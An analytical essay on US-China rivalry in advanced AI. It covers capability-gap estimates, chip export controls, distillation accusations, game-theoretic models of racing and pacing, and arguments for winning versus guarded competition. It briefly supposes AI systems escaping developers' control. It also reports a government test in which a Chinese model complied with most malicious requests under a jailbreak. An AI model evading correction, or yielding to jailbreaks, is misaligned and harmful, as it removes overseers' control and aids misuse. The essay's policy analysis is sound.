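# Competition between states in advanced AI: when rivalry is healthy and when it is harmful

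## The rivalry today and the ideas needed to judge it

The United States and China are competing to build, sell and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Other states take part, but companies in these two countries make most of the strongest models. American officials tend to describe the contest as a race to win, while Chinese officials tend to describe it as competition that can stay healthy. Even so, security experts in both countries have urged their governments to prepare for accidents.

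Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a group that changes every few months. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run models. Governments take an interest in compute because it is physical and expensive, and they can sometimes withhold it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so an American regulation about "SI semiconductors" concerns ordinary AI chips. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A system that escaped its American developers would endanger people in China too, and vice versa.

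### How far apart the two countries are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Estimates of the gap in 2026 vary more widely. In May the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. That result helped prompt the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that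 China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The blogger thezvi disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, estimating a gap of at least four months and probably six. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Four to nine months is a fair reading of these estimates, though serious people put the gap both below and above that range.

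Estimates of the gap differ partly because of how it is calculated. A gap in months measures how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. But models are released at intervals, and a follower's score rarely matches a leader's exactly. Suppose the best American model scores 140 in January, its successor scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in December. The Chinese model is eleven months behind if we count from the weaker American model and five if we count from the stronger. A straight line between the two American scores crosses 145 in April, which makes the gap eight months. The blogger scaling01 sets out these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitted lines. That seems right, though a line hides how uneven the progress was.

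A lag measured in months can also shrink because the leader speeds up, even if the follower isn't catching up. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier rose by 14 points a year on its index from September 2024. At the end of 2025 the best American score in its data was 154.0 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and the best Chinese score was 145.3 (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max). That gap of 8.7 points equals seven and a half months at 14 points a year. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and the best of which are mostly Chinese. Since January the open models had lagged by 8 points, but by only four months. Nearly the same gap in points was about half as long in months, most likely because the frontier was moving faster. The comparison isn't exact, since open versus closed is not quite the same as China versus America.

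None of these scores is very precise, either. Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a gap equal to almost a year of frontier progress.

The choice of test matters at least as much. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found the model's hacking skills significantly below those of the latest frontier models, the same month it topped a coding ranking. Jack Clark, who co-founded Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, called the model brittle in *Import AI 465* (2026) and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to well-known tests at the expense of general ability. The Decoder reported that the British testers estimated that open models more broadly trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

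Percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, and called that a record low, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a headline figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Stanford and Bloomberg figures can't belong to the same series, since 6% would not be a record low after 2.7%. None of these percentages can be converted into months, either. On a test with a maximum score of 100, 97 and 94 look close however long it takes to gain the last three points. All such comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

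### Chips and copied answers

American lawmakers regard their country's dominance in chips as a key advantage. The United States tries to preserve it with export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. The present controls began with a rule of 7 October 2022, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later revised and extended.

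US controls on chip exports to China have moved in both directions. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that in late 2025 President Trump allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the most powerful. The licence terms published in the Federal Register in January 2026 cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American customers, and require buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified that the licence requirement applies to firms headquartered in China wherever their data centres are.

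Chinese companies could avoid the export controls by renting chips abroad. They could train a model on chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, effective immediately. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, because officials think chips sold there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get these licences. Investigators already suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Outsiders don't seem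 to know how much smuggling there is in total, which makes it hard to judge how well the controls work.

Distillation, the other point of friction, is partly a way to make do with fewer chips. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains a smaller "student" on them. The answer to one expensive query can then be used repeatedly. In a typical case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to train an Alibaba model further. Reuters found this case among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, in a review that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

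In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the scale, the use of proxy services that hide who is using the models, and the breach of the American companies' terms. They also call distillation the core of these firms' strategy.

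The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025". But according to Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Either the agencies' dates or their list must be wrong. This doesn't refute the general charge, which rests on much more than one list, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

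The Chinese embassy in Washington has called such American accusations baseless. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials were more measured. They said that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

Accounts differ on how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both camps have an interest in their answer, and neither offered a measurement. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that a developer who relies heavily on it is left waiting for other people's breakthroughs.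 Kimi K3's excellent benchmark scores and weak hacking skills are at least what one would expect from a partly copied model. The dispute matters for more than assigning blame, because a follower who learns from the leader's outputs will slow down somewhat when the leader does. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States.

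### How companies and states drive each other

Companies, rather than governments, build the leading models in the United States and China, mostly for commercial reasons. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. These companies compete with domestic rivals at least as much as with those in the other country.

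But a company's product quickly becomes a concern for governments. Reuters found from more than 80 papers and patents that Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release. Its report, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), treats low prices as part of the danger, since Chinese models sell for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones.

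States also put pressure on companies. Chip controls give Chinese developers a reason to economise on computing power and to distil other developers' models. Beijing encourages distillation to spread cheap AI through manufacturing. When American companies complained about customers who broke their terms of use, the security agencies described the problem as a threat to national technological leadership and called for a response involving allied governments. A company that can present its commercial rival as a national rival has a good argument against any rule that would slow its own work.

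### Three ideas about racing and restraint

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate two situations that look alike from outside. Suppose each country can either race or pace, where pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than it could. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China, with higher numbers being better. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

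**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Take the American side. If China paces, racing brings 5 and pacing 4. If China races, racing brings 2 and pacing 1. Racing is better by one point whatever China does, and the same holds for China. So both race and both get 2, although both could have had 4. Nobody has to be foolish or aggressive for this to happen. Promises don't help much, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep theirs. What can help is a change in the payoffs, for example a penalty for cheating, or repeated dealings in which cheating today costs cooperation tomorrow. (Repetition loses its force if one side expects to win so decisively that there is no tomorrow.)

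One payoff changes if a racing country's hurried systems carry a real chance of loss of control, which would hurt that country too. Racing while its rival paces still gives it a lead, but that outcome is now worth 3 instead of 5.

**Stag hunt**

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can desert to catch a hare alone. If China paces, the United States now does best by pacing too, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3. Once both are pacing, neither gains by switching to racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, with a payoff of 2 rather than 1, so mutual racing is stable as well.

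Which of the two happens depends on trust, and the payoffs in the table show how much is needed. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China pacing. Pacing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is the better choice when *p* is above 50%. If pacing while China races would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 80%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and pacing 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better even if the United States is certain that China will pace.

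Much of the disagreement about AI policy is therefore about one cell of the table, the payoff from racing alone. People who think loss of control is unlikely consider that payoff large and see a prisoner's dilemma, or simply a contest worth winning, while those who think it likely see a stag hunt. Mutual restraint can hold only if both governments see a stag hunt. If one of them still values a solo lead at 5, it will race, and the other's best reply is to race too.

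Trust is hard to build partly because of the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. One state acts to protect itself, another state sees this as a threat, and its response leaves the first state less secure than before. For example, American officials can see the chip controls as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from a rival's army, while Chinese officials can see them as an attempt to hold down China's whole economy, and as a reason to build domestic chips and draw what they can from American models. Washington then sees industrial-scale copying and tightens the controls, as it did in November 2026.

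This description applies only to the extent that both sides mainly want safety. The controls are also meant to preserve an American lead, and Chinese firms would want cheap, capable models with or without them. If one side wants dominance, reassuring it accomplishes little and may even harm the side offering reassurance. The dilemma arises mainly because a frightened state and an ambitious one can act in exactly the same way, so other states can't tell them apart by their actions.

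As a working distinction, rivalry is harmful when one side moves faster by taking a risk that falls on both. A Chinese company that trains a good model with fewer chips hurts its American competitors' sales, but its efficiency adds no shared danger. If a company in either country drops a safety test to release a month earlier, it may benefit, but people everywhere bear the added chance of an accident.

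## The case for winning the race

A government that accepts a shared risk in order to move faster needs a reason, and the usual one is that coming second would be worse. On this view a state should aim to build the most capable AI first and then stay ahead. The argument consists of four claims:

1. AI will decide which countries are rich and militarily strong.
2. An authoritarian government that got ahead would misuse its lead.
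3. The leading country sets the standards that others end up using.
4. A secure lead gives the leader time to be careful.

The Trump administration relies mostly on the claims about power and standards. People who also worry about AI's dangers need the claim about care, because without it the winner might be the first to lose control of a dangerous system.

### From Paris to "whoever wins AI wins"

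Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's view at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Countries would win it, he said, by building power plants and chip factories. He ended with a story about holding the sword of Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution, and said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones. He argued that holding back on AI would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders began, but added that this did not mean dismissing all safety concerns. Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement.

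That July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full title begins with "Winning the Race", turned this outlook into a programme of deregulation, data-centre construction and exports. Its central premise is that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In the accompanying press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable".

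The view came under pressure in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but named no rules, and that he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, was more worried about safety and wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", but he thought that losing the edge over China would itself threaten national security.

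Trump dismissed international oversight of AI as a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations on 22 September, according to *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that he likened AI safety warnings to warnings about climate change. Two days later, before meeting President Xi Jinping, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice (*Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, Business Standard, 2026).

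Xi, by contrast, spoke that day of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Trump's post is therefore a better guide to American policy than to Chinese policy. It suggests that companies should be free to build and that prosecutors should step in if they break the law.

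Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and warns more loudly than most companies about AI's dangers, holds a version of the same view. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic wants, the United States has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the United States has failed to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap, and in use around the world. Unlike the White House, Anthropic dislikes the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage.

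### AI as a source of national power

The White House expects AI to bring an industrial revolution, with new drugs, materials and ways to produce energy. Anthropic explains in more detail how a lead in models would become military strength. A government that controls a model with a new skill, such as guiding drone swarms or finding software flaws, could use it within weeks. AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in one field would become a lead in several.

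Anthropic's main example is its own Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

Critics can answer that a country gains power by using a technology widely, which it can do without having invented the best version. The White House partly concedes this in its plan, where it identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck more than any shortage of good models. Anthropic concedes it too. In its bad scenario, China's models remain slightly weaker than America's, but China shifts the balance of power by adopting them faster.

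Anthropic replies that capability still matters most because it drives the biggest geopolitical changes and much of AI adoption. This argument is stronger for hacking than for the economy. An unknown software flaw is very useful to whoever finds it first, but very little use once the other side has fixed it. But a factory that installs a good model a year late still gets most of the benefit.

The White House's comparison with the space race doesn't support the case much either. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and the United States landed the first people on the Moon. None of these firsts gave one country lasting control over what the other could do in space. To show that AI is different, supporters of winning the race need something like Anthropic's argument that a lead grows because today's models help to build their successors.

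Another problem with "Whoever wins AI wins" is that it applies equally to China. A Chinese official who believes it has every reason to race and to refuse any agreement that would preserve America's lead. In terms of the previous section's tables, believing the slogan raises the payoff each country expects from racing alone, which moves them from a stag hunt towards a prisoner's dilemma.

Supporters reply that China is racing anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched a national chip fund and Made in China 2025, its plan for advanced industry, years before Washington restricted chip sales. That timing is good evidence that American pressure did not create China's ambitions, though it doesn't show how much the pressure has added to them.

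### What an authoritarian leader would do

Rulers have always needed people, such as censors and police, to carry out repression, and those people cost money and sometimes refuse orders. Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove this limit by doing most of the watching and enforcing. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and it notes that China sells such tools to other autocrats.

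Vance accepts this claim as well. In Paris he accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and promised to block them. The Action Plan covers repression less and mostly treats China as a military and commercial adversary that should not benefit from American technology.

But a government doesn't need to lead in AI to repress its own citizens. Last year's models may be good enough to read their messages. A two-year American lead would therefore do little for people in Xinjiang, although it might protect people in other countries from Chinese hacking or military pressure. Anthropic's best answer is its point that developers need chips to run models as well as to train them. A chip shortage would then limit how many people Beijing could watch closely, whichever model it used.

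Others doubt that the United States would be a safe leader. Beijing accuses Washington of pursuing an AI monopoly, according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). Anthropic replies that elected governments should make the decisions about such a technology, and that it objects to authoritarian political systems rather than to the Chinese people. Voters and courts restrain an American president in ways that nobody restrains Xi. But Anthropic's point about human enforcers applies to every government. A president with automated police would also depend less on the consent of officials and be harder to remove after breaking the law. Anyone who favours an American lead for the sake of freedom therefore has a strong reason to want legal limits on the American government's use of AI.

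### Who sets the standards

When a bank or a ministry builds its systems around one country's chips and models, switching becomes expensive. The supplier's decisions about security, censorship and access then affect everyone who depends on those systems. Vance warned his Paris audience about this, citing subsidised 5G and surveillance equipment that he said tied buyers to "an authoritarian master". He wanted American AI to be the "gold standard" instead.

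The Action Plan proposes to sell complete packages of chips, models, software and applications to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. The White House argues that failing to meet foreign demand would push those countries towards America's rivals. The plan also calls for leading American open-weight models, since businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards.

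The country with the best models may not win these customers. Chinese models are much cheaper, and buyers can run the open ones on their own machines. Anthropic takes this danger seriously, and in its bad scenario Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running second-tier models that are good enough. But it argues that better models attract more users, and that businesses have so far adopted Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones. This may hold for banks in rich countries but not for governments with small budgets.

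Supporters of winning also disagree about whether to sell chips to China itself. Sales enlarge the American ecosystem and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, but they also help China catch up in capability. The case for selling therefore depends on whether the size of the ecosystem or the gap in capability matters more. The Action Plan calls for denying adversaries advanced compute, yet Trump later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

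Anthropic firmly supports keeping restricted American chips from China. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to the chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact, and who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. This is evidence against the view that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers, though the executive obviously had an interest in getting the chips.

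The White House and Anthropic also mean somewhat different things by standards. The White House largely means commercial and technical standards, which tend to follow sales. Anthropic hopes that the leader in AI will also shape norms of safety and civil liberties. Customers who buy an American model get its safeguards, but the sale doesn't bind a developer in Beijing. Agreement on safety norms takes diplomacy, and a government that declines to sign summit statements and rejects UN oversight has given up some of its influence over what other countries write. Washington still takes some part in that diplomacy, since the Action Plan tells diplomats to argue in international bodies for rules that favour innovation.

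### Whether a lead leaves room for care

Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In its view, a lead of one or two years would ease both pressures, give democracies "breathing room" to write rules, and give the United States more influence in safety talks with China.

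The administration makes a less developed version of this claim. The White House expects adversaries to soon have models with the same dangerous capabilities that appear in American ones, so it wants government testers to check whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons. Its plan also backs research into interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given answer, but treats poor understanding of AI mainly as an obstacle to using AI for defence. Superville and Tang report that Trump thinks winning the race would help address the risks, but that he didn't explain how.

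The AI model Mythos is the best evidence that a lead in AI can improve safety. With early access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If Chinese developers had released an equally strong model at the same time, attackers could have used it to search for those bugs before they were fixed. This kind of head start helps less against loss of control than against outside attackers, because the leader is the first to face the risk of losing control and can't learn from anyone else's experience.

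Anthropic also argues that it matters who leads, because Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. American government testers found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. This test measures how readily models help criminals, not the risk of losing control. A small lead is not enough to prevent such misuse, because if Chinese companies release comparable open models a few months later, anyone can strip out any safeguards they have, and the American developer's caution will only have delayed the harm.

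The claim is weakest on competition within the United States. A company two years ahead of every Chinese developer may still have a close American rival, and it will face the same pressure to release early. Only common rules could relieve that pressure. Anthropic would reply that a government that doesn't fear China is more likely to make such rules.

Trump's remarks in September count against the idea that a country in the lead will use that lead to be more cautious. He said the United States was ahead and gave that as a reason to keep going. Anthropic describes a contest without a finish line, which doesn't suggest an obvious moment to ease off either. A government that always tries to extend its lead will never use any of it to take more care.

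Followers can catch up while the leader spends time on extra testing, yet in Anthropic's good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. A leader can test more and still extend its lead only if it has a large advantage from another source, which in Anthropic's account is compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With a margin that large, American companies could perhaps test for longer and still pull away.

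Sceptics of the controls think scarcity will push Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that finding such methods takes many experiments, which need compute. Recent reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of the controls, are consistent with this answer. But Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, so its plan depends on widening the lead substantially.

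The paper's three policy recommendations are meant to widen or exploit the lead: closing gaps in the chip controls, deterring distillation and promoting American AI exports. None would require an American company to spend the extra time on safety, and all three would be good for Anthropic's business. Vance told his audience in Paris to ask whether an established company's request for safety regulation would benefit the public or the company, and the same question is fair when a company asks for restrictions on its foreign competitors.

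In his September essay, Anthropic's Amodei called for a slowdown while also urging Washington to keep limiting China's AI development. That is at least an attempt to use the lead to take more care, as the argument requires. The Chinese foreign ministry called his warnings about China "fearmongering", which suggests that it will be hard to build a lead over a rival and win its cooperation on safety at the same time.

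### How other governments talk

Other governments with national AI strategies rarely speak of dominance. At the Paris summit, the French hosts stressed investment, environmental sustainability and making AI accessible to all, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that they also hoped to make Europe a credible contender, and that President Macron promoted France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". But a contender seeks a place in the market, which France can have without anyone else losing.

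China has larger ambitions than it suggested at the summit, where it presented itself as a promoter of open-source AI that would benefit the whole world. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Anthropic notes that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them. A country in second place also has more to gain from talk of sharing than the leader does, so the different ways China and the United States talk about AI are weak evidence that their aims differ.

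## The case for healthy competition with guardrails

Some governments talk about limiting AI competition rather than winning or ending it. In their view, states may compete as hard as they like if they follow a few common rules, which diplomats call guardrails. Xi Jinping expressed a similar view at the White House on 24 September 2026, saying that competition between China and the United States "should be a healthy one and should be kept within bounds", according to AP's *China’s leader urges ‘healthy’ competition with US* (2026). He wanted it to resemble "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle" that one side wins and the other loses.

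The Cold War offers a good example of a guardrail. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments agreed that their ships would keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and stop staging mock attacks. Both navies went on shadowing each other and building new ships, so neither side gave up anything it was competing for.

A shared rule on AI testing could work in the same way. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rival, and a thorough safety test takes three months. If only the American company runs the test, its lead shrinks to three months, so it has a reason to skip the test. If both run it, the lead stays at six months and people in both countries are safer. The rule prevents either company from gaining time by skipping the test, but leaves them free to compete in other ways.

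This is the most attractive version of the idea, but some governments that praise healthy competition are asking for something quite different from this kind of rule.

### "Healthy" and "vicious"

Xi applied the word "healthy" to the whole relationship, which includes trade and Taiwan. On AI he went further, telling Trump in their talks that the two countries compete but have even more reasons to cooperate, and that they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". He also wanted them to discuss risks, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. This account comes from Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), the state news agency's official summary of the meeting, which also reports that Trump called for more cooperation because AI affects the future of humanity. In his own post that day, Trump was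 much less enthusiastic, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

Both of Xi's images favour the country that is behind. In a race of catching up, no country keeps its lead for good, and the leader has no one to catch up with. The United States would also lose more by agreeing to stop guarding, because it has the better chips and models.

Ten days earlier, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun had used the opposite term, "vicious competition", in his reply to the American executives who wanted a slowdown. He said that it would only hamper global AI governance, as would "fear-mongering" and "confrontation", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He didn't define "vicious competition", but he probably had in mind the limits on chip sales to China that Amodei wanted to keep.

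China's commerce ministry had been blunter on 9 September, after Washington accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and suppressing competition, casting China as competition's defender.

Beijing had rejected Amodei's proposed solution, but it accepted at least part of his account of the problem. Guo sounded different on 15 September, when a reporter asked how China assessed the risks of AI. He said governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) doesn't record an answer on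 whether China itself would slow down.

### How Beijing came to accept competition

Chinese officials once objected to the word "competition". In July 2021 Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng told American diplomats that their talk of competing, collaborating and confronting was a thinly veiled attempt to contain China. Beijing preferred to talk about cooperation, including in its early statements on AI.

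In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked countries to keep AI under human control. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Beijing still presents these two positions together. The second was plainly aimed at the American chip controls, then a year old.

In July 2025, China expanded both requests in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). On access, it proposed to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to let "non-sensitive" technology flow freely. On safety, it proposed timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats and an emergency response. It also suggested platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. None of the plan's 13 points mentions competition. The plan also leaves open who decides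 which technology is sensitive, the central question in the dispute over chips.

The word "healthy" entered US-China relations through general diplomacy. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability". According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said this included "healthy stability with competition within proper limits". The account doesn't mention AI, but the two governments agreed after the visit to hold talks on it.

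The new wording didn't replace the old one everywhere. In June, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation" and called for a "non-discriminatory environment" for its development (China Daily, 2026). Beijing seems more accepting of competition when Xi is describing two great powers than when a spokesperson is addressing poorer countries.

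Those countries were the main audience for Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July, his first in person at China's annual World AI Conference. In the speech (Xi 2026, *Full text*, China Daily), he called for early-warning and emergency systems and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a standard Chinese complaint about export controls.

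The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group sees WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains that Japan, Britain, India and others have joined. He said China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*).

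When a reporter asked how WAICO would relate to the UN's work on AI, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China was committed to governance under the UN framework, but he didn't explain which body would do what (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026)). WAICO may well help poorer countries get AI training and weather warnings. It is less suited to setting limits on the rivalry, since neither WAICO nor Pax Silica brings the two main rivals together.

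### American and European versions

American officials began talking about guardrails before Chinese officials did. In a video meeting with Xi in November 2021, President Biden asked for "common-sense guardrails" to keep competition from turning into conflict. His administration called this responsible competition, or managing competition responsibly. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd developed a similar idea, "managed strategic competition", in *The Avoidable War* (2022). He wanted the two governments to understand each other's red lines, compete openly in everything short of war, and cooperate where their interests overlap.

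Biden's officials were mostly worried about warships, aircraft and Taiwan, and they did not think guardrails required them to share technology. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now needed as large a lead as possible in some, including advanced chips. The chip controls followed on 7 October. Five days later the administration published a National Security Strategy that promised to manage competition with China responsibly.

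Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, has similarly combined the two ideas. In February 2026 he said of the relationship in general, "We are going to be rivals, but we want the rivalry to be fair" (Business Recorder, *Bessent says US, China could have very productive relationship*, 2026). In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By September he was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", though he began the same statement by saying that the United States remained the leader (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026).

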